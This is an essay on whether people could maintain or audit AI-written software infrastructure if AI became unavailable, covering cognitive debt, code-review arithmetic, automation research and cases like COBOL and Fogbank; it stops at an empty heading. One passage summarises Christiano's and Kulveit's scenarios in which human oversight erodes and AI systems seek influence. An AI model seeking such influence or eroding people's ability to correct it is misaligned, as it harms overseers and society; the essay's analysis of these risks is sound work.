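# AI-Designed Infrastructure That No Human Can Maintain or Audit

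## What it means to maintain and audit a system, and how people lose the ability

AI systems now write a large part of the code at some of the biggest software companies, and also produce chip layouts, mathematical proofs and research software. Some of this output goes into infrastructure, the systems that many other activities depend on. Researchers and programmers worry that such systems may outgrow any person's understanding, so that nobody could repair them or reliably say what they do if the AI that built them became unavailable. No one has yet observed a vital AI-built system that had to keep running without any AI to maintain it. The evidence is indirect and comes from arguments about how people come to understand programs, the history of old systems whose builders have gone, experiments and surveys among programmers, and a few episodes in which users lost access to a particular AI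 model.

### Operating, maintaining and auditing

People can use a system for years without being able to maintain or audit it. Maintaining a system means repairing it, adapting it to new conditions and extending it. A householder can operate a gas boiler by setting the thermostat, but she has to call an engineer when a valve sticks, or when the gas supplier changes the mixture and the burner needs a new setting. Auditing a system means establishing, well enough to rely on, what it does and does not do. The householder cannot do this either, because she cannot tell from the warmth of her house whether the boiler is also leaking carbon monoxide.

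Software has no physical parts that wear out, but it still needs maintenance because the world around it changes and its users keep wanting new features. Auditing it is hard because nobody can list everything a program should not do. *Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) gives the example of an interface in which an item turns completely transparent when the user drags it. No programmer would think to write a test for that. Tests cover behaviour that someone thought of in advance, so a program can pass all of them and still do things that nobody knows about.

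### Naur's program theory

Explanations of what a maintainer knows usually start with a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Peter Naur, published as *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985). Naur argued that the main product of programming is the knowledge programmers build up while they work, and that the program text and documentation are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. For Ryle, a person has a theory of an activity if she can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

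According to Naur, programmers who have the theory of a program can do three things that go beyond anything in the documents. They can say which aspect of the world each part of the program corresponds to, justify why each part is as it is, and see where a requested change belongs by recognising how it resembles something the program already does. His argument that documents cannot carry this knowledge rests largely on the last ability. People recognise such resemblances much as they recognise a face or a tune, without criteria they could write down, so no rules in a manual could replace the person who sees them.

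In one of Naur's two cases, a group of programmers (group A) had written a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B had the annotated program text, extensive written design discussion and a contract for personal advice from group A. Several of the major designs it submitted still ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and patched the program in ways that would have destroyed its power and simplicity. Group A saw this at once and proposed simple alternatives. Other programmers in group B's organisation later took over the compiler without group A's help. About ten years on, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible, but that shapeless additions had made it entirely ineffective.

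The other case was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it for years, and they could not think of any further documentation that would help them. The programmers who ran particular installations had the documentation and full guidance, but they regularly hit problems that the first group solved easily.

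Naur therefore called a program alive while a team that has its theory controls its changes, and dead once that team dissolves. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results, so its death shows only when someone asks for a modification that nobody can make intelligently. He wrote that rebuilding the theory from the documents alone is "strictly impossible", but in the same passage he expected that new programmers would nearly always know something of the original theory. He allowed that revival might work, though it would be costly and the new theory might not quite fit the old program text. He advised discarding that text and letting the new team solve the problem afresh.

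The claim is therefore stronger about recovering the original theory than about forming a workable one, which can be enough for people who have to take over a system. Naur's own compiler case also suggests this, since programmers without the theory were still modifying the compiler after a decade, although its structure suffered. Two recollected cases also cannot show how often such decay happens, or how long a capable team would need to form a workable theory from the documents alone.

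Naur had in mind a theory that people once held and then took away with them, but nobody may ever have held a theory of code that an AI system generates. Ginac (2026), in *Epistemological Debt*, distinguishes two ways that maintainers end up without an accurate theory of a system. In non-construction, a maintainer who is new to the system lets the AI make the changes and never forms a theory of it. In divergence, a maintainer has a sound theory but doesn't update it as generated changes alter the system. Ginac imagines an engineer who designed the part of a payment service that retries failed payments. Over six months she reviews and approves a series of generated changes to it, and all the tests pass. Then customers start seeing duplicate charges. Relying on her outdated theory, she goes straight to the check she designed to catch duplicates, which compares a key attached to each payment,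 and finds it working. The fault is elsewhere, because one of the changes moved the step that creates the key, so every retry now arrives with a new key and looks like a new payment.

The example is invented, and the framework has not been tested. Ginac says that an experiment on programmers learning an unfamiliar software library supports non-construction, but that nobody has measured divergence. He proposes distinguishing either condition from inattention by instructing the maintainer to check carefully. If she then finds the fault, her attention had lapsed, but if she still cannot, she has no current theory to apply.

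### Cognitive debt and its rival names

Programmers now call the resulting gap cognitive debt, after "technical debt", Ward Cunningham's 1992 metaphor for the extra work that later results from shipping immature code in a hurry. Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, took up the newer term in a blog post of 9 February 2026, after teaching a course in which student teams built software products. By the seventh or eighth week, one team could not make even simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code. When Storey asked further, none of them could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were supposed to work together. Later that month, Storey defined cognitive debt as the gap that accumulates between a system's evolving structure and its team's shared understanding of how and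 why it works and how to change it.

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026), a paper from the following month, distinguishes three kinds of debt. Technical debt is problems in the code, cognitive debt is lost understanding among people, and intent debt is goals, constraints and reasons that nobody wrote down. Missing intent makes auditing especially hard, because an auditor who does not know what a system is for can describe its behaviour but cannot judge whether it is wrong.

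Storey writes that developers have long worked with partial understanding. No single developer ever understood all of a large system, and developers copied code and used libraries they did not understand. To change a system safely, a team's members need to understand enough of it between them. In her account, AI makes gaps in that understanding grow faster and makes them harder to notice. Writing code by hand, even messy code, gives a person at least a partial picture of it, which accepting generated code may not.

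Some of her readers objected that this is only bad engineering, which clear specifications, careful review and good documentation would prevent. Storey agreed in principle, but replied that AI makes new structure so easy to add that even disciplined teams must deliberately hold back from adding it. Others doubt that the understanding is needed, since managers have always had to trust work whose details they do not follow. That comparison works only as long as someone, or something, still knows the details and is available to act on them.

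Naur's advice to throw the program away and start again has become easier to follow, because an AI system can rewrite a feature in minutes or hours. Storey suggests that a team might rebuild its understanding by having an agent reimplement a feature with different tests or a different design, but Ginac calls such quick rewrites useless, because people gained their theory of the program by doing the work that the rewrite leaves out. Whether the remedy works probably depends on what people do while the agent rewrites the code, but neither author offers data.

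The vocabulary has not settled. In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 blog posts, articles and similar sources by practitioners and describe cognitive debt as still loosely defined, with "comprehension debt", "epistemic debt" and "competence debt" also in use. Ginac's near-synonym, "epistemological debt", is the share of a system's behaviour that no maintainer can currently explain. Some psychologists and education researchers instead use "cognitive debt" to mean the weakening of a person's own mental engagement or skill through reliance on AI.

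These terms measure different things. Osmani's comprehension debt is the gap between how much code exists and how much of it any person understands, so every unread line adds to it. Tavantzis and colleagues compare the understanding people have with the understanding their work requires, so an unread line adds nothing until someone needs to know what it does. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) applies the same idea to one person and one task. The measure based on need suits the question of maintenance better, but it means that debt can rise even when the code and the people stay the same. A team that leaves repairs to an AI system needs little understanding of its own, but if the AI becomes unavailable, the team suddenly needs much more.

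### Unread and incomprehensible systems

None of these definitions covers whether people could understand the system if they tried. No one has studied an unread system, although competent people could understand it with enough time. No person or team could understand an incomprehensible system with any feasible effort. Understanding an unread system takes time, staff and perhaps training. Those would not help with an incomprehensible system, so people would have to replace it or find some way of checking it from outside.

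Most current evidence concerns systems whose code people have not read. Storey remarks that developers may have "lost the plot" even where the agents' code would be easy to understand. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that many staff at the company, which makes the Claude models, thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal to it by the time of writing. The company's idea of quality includes how easily another engineer can understand the code and build on it. These are opinions, not shared by all staff, from a company that sells the product. By contrast, *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build AI agents for software engineering, found that agents' code was difficult to understand and develop further, but that does not show the code was incomprehensible.

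Whether people can understand a system depends partly on how much time they have. A team may be able to understand a system in six months but not in the few hours it has during an outage. Code that is simple line by line can also accumulate faster than the people responsible for it can read it. If no feasible amount of reading would let them catch up, the system as a whole is incomprehensible in practice, even though each part is clear.

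### How much code AI writes

Among companies that state their method, Anthropic reports the highest company-wide share of AI-written code. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, a coding agent (an AI system that writes, runs and changes code over many steps with little human direction). The figure counts lines that reached production and that the company could attribute to Claude. Anthropic calls it conservative, partly because other automatic tools generated some of the remaining lines. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but the volume still matters here because somebody would have to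 read the code. The company reports that human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change before it can merge.

Google's share is nearly as high. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* gives the company's own figures as 25% of new code in October 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% in April 2026. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described the code as AI-generated and "approved by engineers". An engineer can approve a change without understanding it, and neither company publishes a measure of what its reviewers understood.

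Both figures are self-reported by companies with an interest in showing that their AI works, and they may not count the same thing. Elsewhere the shares have been lower. Fortune (2026) noted in January that Microsoft had put its share at about 30% in April 2025 and that Salesforce had given a similar number. It also cited an estimate that was not self-reported, from a study in the journal *Science*, that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions by US programmers on GitHub, the largest public host of code. These numbers are older than Anthropic's and Google's, which rose fast enough to suggest that the older ones are out of date. They still indicate that the leading AI companies are not representative of the average firm.

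### Four degrees of withdrawal

How much this matters depends on what becomes unavailable. Withdrawal, the loss of access to the AI that builds or maintains a system, has four degrees.

A team may lose access to one model because its supplier retires or blocks it, while other models of similar ability remain available. The team then mainly has to switch models, adjust its instructions and check that the new model handles the old code, which takes little human understanding of the system.

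Losing a whole supplier is more disruptive, because the team also loses the tools, permissions and habits it has built around that supplier's models. Relying on a single tool makes this worse. Ginac cites a November 2025 memo, reported by Reuters, in which Amazon recommended its own coding tool, Kiro, and closed off support for outside alternatives. Amazon is unlikely to cut itself off, but a customer that adopted the same policy for a tool it buys would have no alternative that its staff had practised using if the seller stopped serving it.

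If all frontier models, the most capable ones of the day, became unavailable, people could still run weaker models on their own machines. Oertel and colleagues used a modest one, Qwen3-32B, which they ran locally for data protection, with its reasoning mode switched off. Given only the description of a small grade-calculating exercise, the model failed on its first attempt in all ten tries, although it could produce correct code for all the study's exercises when it had enough context. A team with a better local model, or the same one with reasoning on, would presumably be less exposed to that loss.

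The last degree is the loss of all AI. People then have to maintain the system themselves, with whatever theory of it they have or can build. A routine that one developer described in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* shows how far some teams are from this. He asks the AI to analyse and fix a bug, then reruns the tests. The routine still works after a change of model, and probably after a change of supplier, but without any AI it fails at the first step. Some theorists argue that by then people may no longer be able to take over.

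## Theoretical arguments about whether people could take such systems back

The case that people could not take over AI-built software draws mainly on three works about other subjects. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes what happens to plant operators' skills when machines take over routine control. *What failure looks like* (2019), an online post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes a hypothetical society that could not recover if its automated systems failed together. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over economies, culture and states without any AI system seizing power. Their reasoning can be applied to software as a five-step argument.

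1. AI systems write and change code faster than the people responsible for it can read it.
2. Because people no longer do the writing, nobody forms a program theory in Naur's sense.
3. The engineers who could have formed one retire, move on or lose their skills through disuse. Firms train few replacements because they expect AI to do the work.
4. Other systems come to depend on the code, so a long interruption would do damage far beyond the firm that owns it.
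5. Whenever an owner considers switching the AI off and relearning the system, carrying on is cheaper.

Pessimists conclude that people will not take the systems back, and could not if they had to. These claims need separate support. The losses from switching off the AI explain why owners never choose to take over. If the AI is withdrawn, they have no choice, and the outcome depends on whether people can learn the system before the damage becomes severe. An airline that would never choose to give up its scheduling AI might still employ enough engineers to manage without it.

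### Skills that fade when machines do the work

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mostly about automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. The plants' designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to people, which usually included watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, making the output swing around the target. Bainbridge pointed out that this skill deteriorates without use. An expert who has spent years watching an automatic system may therefore perform like a beginner when she has to take over. This usually happens when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than normal.

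The knowledge behind the skill fades too. According to Bainbridge, operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, and they understand and remember little of what they hear in a classroom unless they also practise. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run plants by hand, and that later generations would not have their skills. Software firms may be in a similar position, since most of the engineers who review AI-written code learned by writing code themselves. A firm can seem well prepared to take over from AI until those engineers leave. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog post, applies Bainbridge's paper to people who monitor AI agents in office work. Practitioners in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) already name over-reliance on AI, and the cognitive dependence it causes,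 as a risk.

Her argument is weaker for software that does not need an immediate repair. She concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they have time, but are less effective under time pressure. She recommended automatic shutdown for plants that were simple and cheap to shut down. The hard cases she described were processes that someone has to keep stable while working out what is wrong, such as an aircraft in flight. An engineer could take a week to fix a program that produces monthly sales reports, but a payment network cannot be down that long.

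Bainbridge thought that owners could preserve operators' manual skills by giving them a short period of manual control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. Some operators took manual control on their own, and at one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to prevent it. Software teams could similarly repair some faults each month without AI. Such practice costs money, though, and Bainbridge suspected that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

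### Why owners might let the ability go

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to discourage this kind of spending. A firm that insists on strict human oversight is at a disadvantage against firms that hand more decisions to AI, and may eventually be unable to compete. Skills can start to decline before AI is good enough to replace them, because firms and workers who expect AI to take over a task stop investing in learning it. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. It reinforces itself because a shortage of skilled people makes the switch to AI more necessary. They add that human review of AI decisions may itself depend on more AI.

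"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies and states have served human interests partly because they needed human labour and cooperation. A government that lives on oil revenue, for instance, depends less on its citizens than one that has to tax them. The paper is not about code, but its reasoning extends to code. While people maintain a program, any part they cannot follow leads to slow repairs and mistaken changes, so its owner has a standing reason to keep the code readable. Once an AI does the maintenance, only the AI has to be able to follow the code, and that safeguard is gone. The code will not necessarily become unreadable to people, though, because models that learned to program from human code may well go on writing in a human style.

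Christiano's post considers what happens when society depends on automated systems generally. In his scenario, people at first correct systems that go wrong, but correction gradually becomes too complex for human reasoning and has to rely on automated trial and error as well. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Eventually society could not recover if many automated systems broke down together, which he calls a correlated automation failure. He thinks this would probably happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when people are already struggling. Reducing dependence beforehand might be very expensive, and people may not do it without a clear warning. If they are good at containing small failures, the medium-sized ones that could have warned them may never happen.

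Much of this scenario involves AI systems that seek influence for themselves, but maintenance could collapse even if no system did. If thousands of firms rely on one supplier's model and the supplier goes bankrupt, they all lose their maintainer on the same day and then compete for the same engineers.

Christiano and Kulveit's group both reason from incentives, and neither estimates when recovery would become impossible. Some incentives also favour human understanding. DT Next's *The big bang*, a shortened New York Times story about the surge in AI-written code, reports that Sachin Kamdar, a co-founder of the AI agent company Elvex, made it a rule that a human must review all the company's code. Otherwise, he reasoned, the code would break something and nobody would know why. One start-up's rule is weak evidence, but it shows that an owner may see human understanding as protection for the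 business. The competitive argument is strongest where failures are rare, or where someone other than the owner bears the harm.

### How many readers it takes to keep up

The claim that AI builds faster than people read is the easiest one to put into numbers. Suppose that N people each read code for h hours a month and cover r lines an hour, while c lines of code change each month. They keep up only if

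N × r × h ≥ c

The Star's *The Big Bang* (2026), an excerpt of the same New York Times story, gives a value for c. After a financial services company began using Cursor, an AI coding tool, its output rose from 25,000 lines of code a month to 250,000, and a backlog of one million lines built up awaiting review. The figures come second-hand from Joni Klippert, the chief executive of StackHawk, a security start-up that was working with the company and that benefits from concern about unreviewed code.

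A common recommendation for r, the review rate, is 200 lines an hour. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied records from the Personal Software Process, a method in which programmers log and review their own work. They found that reviewing 200 lines an hour or less was effective, and that reviewers at that rate caught more than half of the defects in code. A 2008 talk hosted by NDIA, a US defence industry association, also called about 200 lines an hour the "sweet spot". CMCrossroads, a site for software professionals, set a higher limit of 500 lines an hour, and gave 200 lines as a good size for one review and 400 as the absolute maximum. A large study that Conley quotes on his blog found that reviewers who went faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases.

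If each person reads for 100 hours a month, or about five hours every working day, one reader covers 20,000 lines a month. That is a generous estimate for staff who also have other duties. At this rate, the company needed two readers before Cursor and 13 afterwards.

If the AI disappears and nobody adds more code, the backlog stays at one million lines. Reading it would take 5,000 hours, or ten months for a team of five. This estimate depends heavily on reading speed.

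| Lines read per hour | Lines per reader per month | Readers needed for 250,000 lines a month | Months for five readers to clear 1,000,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 25 | 20 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 13 | 10 |
| 400 | 40,000 | 7 | 5 |

At 200 lines an hour, five readers cover 100,000 of the 250,000 new lines each month, so the backlog grows by 150,000 lines a month. After t months, the same team needs t × (c / (N × r × h) − 1) further months to catch up, assuming no new code arrives, where c is the number of new lines a month, N the number of readers, r the lines each reads an hour, and h the hours each spends reading a month. These five readers would need a month and a half to clear each month's backlog, or three years to clear two years' backlog. If the company had kept only the two readers it needed before Cursor, they would have fallen a million lines behind in less than five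 months.

Hiring more reviewers may be difficult. According to DT Next, Joe Sullivan, an adviser to the investment firm Costanoa Ventures, says the world does not have enough application security engineers for American companies alone. One participant interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) estimated that reviewing code an AI had written in one pass took three to four times as long as generating it. By that estimate, an agent generating code throughout the working day would occupy three or four reviewers.

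### Why reading is only a lower bound

The 200-line rate comes from people looking for defects, and Kemerer and Paulk's programmers were reviewing code they had written themselves. They already had a theory of that code and could still miss nearly half the defects. Someone new to the code would probably read more slowly or understand less.

Reading also teaches less than doing. If Bainbridge is right that people learn a process by acting on it, a team that has read a million lines is like an operator who has finished the classroom course but never controlled the plant. The team still has to make changes, see what breaks and correct its ideas. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that most of the lifetime cost of software comes from maintaining and extending it. The hours in the table cover only reading the backlog once, not that later work.

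Parts of a program also affect one another. Reading time grows in proportion to the number of lines, but the number of possible interactions grows much faster. A system of 1,000 modules, or separate parts, has 499,500 possible pairs. Kraut and Streeter observed in *Coordination in Large Scale Software Development* (around 1990) that much software consists of thousands of modules that must fit together perfectly. Their example was a disruption to AT&T's long-distance telephone network, caused by interactions between modules that engineers had introduced while updating the software. Five readers who each understand a different fifth of the code may still miss a fault of this kind.

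The assumption that the code stays frozen is also optimistic. Withdrawing the AI stops it from adding code, but laws, suppliers and attackers keep changing, so the team has to repair the system while still learning how it works.

### Nobody understood the old systems either

One reply to pessimists is that people have never needed to understand a system completely to maintain it. Samuel Arbesman's book *Overcomplicated* (2016) argues that many technologies are already too complex for any one person to understand fully, and that people should study them somewhat as biologists study living things. People have long built and maintained software this complex. Kraut and Streeter described many systems as far beyond the ability of any individual or small group to understand in detail, and mentioned that the ground-control software for the Apollo spacecraft ran to about 23 million lines.

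*A field study of the software design process for large systems* (Curtis, Krasner and Iscoe, 1988) only partly supports this reply. It drew on interviews with staff on 17 large projects and identified the thin spread of knowledge about the application as one of three main problems. Passages from the study that Ralph Johnson collected on a programmers' wiki, in *Field Study Of The Software Design Process For Large Systems*, also report that on about a third of the projects one designer had remarkable control over the direction and outcome. Colleagues sometimes described this person as having saved the system. One speaker quoted there said that somebody had to spend a hundred million dollars to put that knowledge in his head. So the systems did not need a person who knew everything, but many relied on one or two people who knew far more than the rest.

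The other staff could also ask each other. Kraut and Streeter surveyed 563 people on 65 software projects at a large telecommunications developer and found that they got much of their information directly from other people. Respondents rated discussions with colleagues as more valuable than the frequency of those discussions would predict. Knowledge spread thinly over 150 people is awkward to use, but a maintainer who lacks a piece of it can find the colleague who has it.

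When no human has read a system, its maintainers ask the AI how it works. If the AI is withdrawn, there may be no one who ever knew why a given part works as it does. The history of large projects shows that no single person needs to understand a whole system, but it doesn't show that people can maintain a system with parts that no human ever understood.

### Modules and their limits

Good design can also reduce how much anyone needs to understand. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that complex systems tend to consist of subsystems that are strongly connected internally but only weakly connected to each other. He called such systems nearly decomposable. Someone who works on one subsystem can mostly ignore the inner workings of the others and consider only their overall effect.

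If this holds for a program, the first repair could come much sooner than the ten months in the example. Suppose the million lines consist of 1,000 modules of 1,000 lines each, and a fault lies in a module that exchanges data with ten others. An engineer would read that module and perhaps 50 lines from each of the ten describing what it accepts and returns. That is 1,500 lines, or seven and a half hours at 200 lines an hour. A team could begin repairing the system in the first week and would learn its parts as they broke.

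The estimate assumes that the engineer knows which module is at fault and that the modules behave as their interfaces specify. These assumptions can fail, as when Ginac's invented payment engineer checked the part she knew while the fault lay elsewhere. AI-written code may be especially likely to violate them. Several participants in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* described generated code as syntactically correct and locally coherent, but problematic in its fit with the architecture and in how easily people could explain or maintain it. The study interviewed few people, and their accounts do not show how common the problem is. If it is common, individual modules will look easy to understand, and the difficulties will be in how they work together.

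Kraut and Streeter similarly doubted that modular design could eliminate coordination problems in human teams. Even when a design has few interfaces, people with different perspectives still have to agree on what to build and fit the pieces together, and a coordination problem that disappears at one level tends to come back at another.

A firm could act on Simon's point by letting agents write freely inside modules while people decide on and read every change to the boundaries between them. If boundaries made up 5% of the 250,000 lines changed each month, which is only an assumption, one person could read all 12,500 lines. People would also have to keep refusing boundary changes that are quick to generate and seem harmless, which Storey reports is hard even for disciplined teams.

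### Cheap AI labour as a remedy

The most optimistic reply is that AI can undo the problem it creates, because a system that writes a million lines of code with little effort can also explain, test and simplify them, or replace them with something shorter. Storey notes that AI systems show growing promise at reorganising code, generating tests and reviewing changes, so the technical debt in a program may fall while its team's cognitive debt rises. Such a program would be in better condition than most legacy code, but the people who took it over would know less about it.

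If AI explanations doubled reading speed to 400 lines an hour, the company would need seven readers instead of 13. This assumes the explanations are accurate, which has to be judged from the evidence on checking systems from outside. Faster reading would also not replace practice. An AI can write the manual for almost nothing, but engineers still have to spend hours learning the system themselves, and competition discourages firms from paying for those hours.

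Rebuilding a system could reduce the amount of code people have to learn. *The 'Million AI Monkeys' Hypothesis & Real-World Projects*, a programmer's blog post, compares two programs that connect to services such as messaging apps. OpenClaw has about half a million lines, mostly AI-generated. NanoClaw has about 500, because it uses an AI model to add each connection when a user wants it. At 200 lines an hour, one person could read NanoClaw's core in an afternoon, while OpenClaw would take 2,500 hours. However, NanoClaw leaves out much of what OpenClaw contains and needs a model to add it. Without a model, users would still have a core that one person can understand, but they would have to add new connections by hand.

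Having AI explain or rewrite the code works best when a firm loses only some of its access to AI. If one supplier withdraws, the firm can ask another supplier's model to do this work. If the firm loses all capable AI, it has only the explanations, tests and simplifications it made beforehand. These are cheap to make, which weakens the claim that keeping people able to take over always costs too much, but the firm has to make them while everything is running well and the need isn't obvious.

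### Unread systems and incomprehensible ones

The strength of the pessimistic argument depends on whether people could understand the system if they tried. If they could but haven't yet read it, the argument is weaker. AI can produce code faster than people can read it, but once the AI is withdrawn, the amount left to read is fixed. At 200 lines an hour, a million lines would take 5,000 hours. The claim that a program theory never forms is also too strong for an unread system, since a competent team could probably still form a workable one.

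When other systems depend on the code, people have less time to understand it, though the code itself is no harder to understand. If those who rely on a system can manage without repairs for T months, a backlog of B lines needs B / (r × h × T) readers. The million-line backlog needs 50 readers when T = 1. Understanding the whole system within a week would take 200 people reading for 25 hours each, and they would then have to combine what they had learned. Good modules reduce the time pressure because the team can repair the most urgent faults before reading the rest.

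The loss of experts matters most in the long run. If the engineers who could study a system retire and nobody trains successors, code that was merely unread becomes incomprehensible in practice, even if it never changes. Training new engineers takes years, far longer than reading the backlog, and on Bainbridge's account they need practice as well as instruction. The loss is also slow and visible, because an owner can track how many people could take over a system much more easily than measure what they understand.

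The two kinds of system differ most in the cost of switching them off. The owner of an unread system can estimate the cost of staying ready to do so, which in the example is roughly the wages of 13 readers. The owner can choose not to pay this, but a regulator or a large customer could insist on it. The owner of an incomprehensible system would have to pay for a replacement. Kraut and Streeter put the effort behind a million lines at around 500 staff-years, counting analysts, testers, writers and managers. Modern tools would lower that figure even without AI, and the replacement might be much smaller than the original. By comparison, one person could read a million lines in a little over four years.

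## Historical cases of systems that outlived the people who built them

Long before AI could write code, people were taking over systems whose builders were gone. Their experience gives a rough idea of what people might have to relearn when they take over AI-built software, how long that might take and how much it might cost.

### COBOL in government

Many governments and banks still depend on programs their staff wrote decades ago in COBOL, a programming language for business records that dates from 1959. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 10 critical federal systems in *Agencies Need to Develop Modernization Plans for Critical Legacy Systems* (2019). The systems were between 8 and 51 years old and together cost about $337 million a year to run. GAO was concerned that people who know COBOL are becoming scarcer and more expensive.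 It repeated the review in *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025), and 8 of the 11 systems it selected still used outdated languages.

The hardware can be as hard to replace as the programmers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, rated 51 of its 138 systems unsustainable, according to a 2024 Government Accountability Office review cited in International Business Times UK's *Why Did the FAA Issue a Nationwide Ground Stop on Friday* (2026). Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports that the agency's head told Congress that FAA facilities still use floppy disks and that workers sometimes 3D-print parts for obsolete machines.

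The pandemic tested such systems at the state level. In the last week of March 2020, more than six million Americans filed new claims for unemployment benefits, while the weekly record before that month was 695,000. On 4 April the governor of New Jersey, Phil Murphy, asked the public for volunteers who knew COBOL, because the state's benefit system was more than 40 years old. Retired programmers offered to help, and IBM and an industry group, the Open Mainframe Project, set up free training and a forum where volunteers could find work.

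The historian Mar Hicks argued in *Built to Last* (2020) that COBOL got too much of the blame. Hicks wrote that the part that broke in New Jersey was the website where people filed claims, which was written in Java, a much newer language. Florida's system also collapsed that spring, although the state had launched it only in 2013, at a cost of about $77 million. Hicks thought the underlying problem was that states had cut the staff who maintained the old programs.

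The economist Michael Navarrete found in *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* that card spending fell by 2.8 percentage points more in states that processed unemployment claims with COBOL than in other states. The share of claims delayed by more than 70 days also rose by at least 2.1 points more in the COBOL states. His comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the language from the effect of the neglect that Hicks describes, since a state that never replaced its system may also have stopped paying for people to maintain it.

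The states' COBOL code had gone unread, but people could still understand it. COBOL has manuals, working compilers and living experts, so the states could buy or borrow the missing knowledge, but not within the few weeks that claimants could wait.

Replacing an old software system can take years. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia spent five years and more than A$1 billion moving its core banking off COBOL, finishing in 2012. The US Social Security Administration had more than 60 million lines of COBOL in 2016. One person reading 200 lines an hour would need more than 300,000 hours to read them all.

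### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material used in several American nuclear warheads, including the W76, which submarines carry on Trident missiles. Workers at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it from 1975 to 1989, and the government later shut down the production facility. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the warheads, decided to refurbish the W76 and found that it needed more Fogbank.

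*NNSA and DOD Need to More Effectively Manage the Stockpile Life Extension Program* (GAO, 2009) reports that NNSA had kept few records of how workers made the warhead material Fogbank in the 1980s, and that almost everyone with expertise in it had retired or left. NNSA built a new facility, but its first attempts at full production failed. By GAO's account, solving the problem cost $69 million and delayed the first refurbished warhead by at least a year.

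*Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009), an article in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, explains the failure. The new engineers had closely reconstructed the old process, but their product still had the wrong properties. They eventually traced the difference to a raw material. The modern supply went through a cleaning step that removed an impurity Fogbank needed to form its proper structure. The original makers had not known the impurity was necessary. They had set only an upper limit on it, and their supply happened to contain enough.

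Complete records and a full set of retired experts would therefore not have been enough, because Fogbank depended partly on something its makers had never known. Naur's program theory covers what makers know about their system, so it does not account for this kind of accident. AI-written software could easily contain similar ones. The engineers found the one in Fogbank because they had a standard for the finished material and saw that their product fell short of it. Without that standard, they could have followed the documented process perfectly and passed a bad batch.

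Software is easier to recover in one respect, because an exact copy of a program contains everything its authors put into it, whether or not they understood it, and people can run the copy as often as they like. But the copy does not include the conditions the program implicitly depends on, such as a type of processor or a pattern of traffic.

### Tacit knowledge in weapons design

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi had predicted something like this for nuclear weapons as a whole. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) draws on their interviews with weapons designers, many of them at the American laboratories of Los Alamos and Livermore. The designers had physics textbooks, drawings and large computer programs, but they also relied on judgement about which simplifications in the programs they could trust and whether a change to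 a proven design was small enough to be safe. They had learned this judgement by designing weapons beside experienced colleagues and comparing their predictions with the results of nuclear tests.

MacKenzie and Spinardi called such knowledge tacit because people pass it on by working together, not by writing it down. They argued that if people stopped designing nuclear weapons for long enough and no new generation learned the work, this knowledge would die out and the weapons would be, in an important sense, uninvented. Anyone who wanted to build them again would have the documents, but the work would be closer to inventing them than copying them.

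Part of their evidence was that later programmes had found the work hard, even with help. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs and still needed about four years after the war to test a copy, longer than the original project had taken. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Soviet engineers spent much of that time building the reactors and plants that produce plutonium, which greater design skill would not have shortened.

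They also acknowledged that reinvention has advantages, since people who try again know the thing can be done, and later computers and instruments may replace some of the lost judgement. In the case of Fogbank, the knowledge disappeared within a generation, but the engineers who needed it recovered it in under ten years. They had a rich sponsor that could not do without the material, and warheads from the original run to compare with.

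### Outsiders with little money

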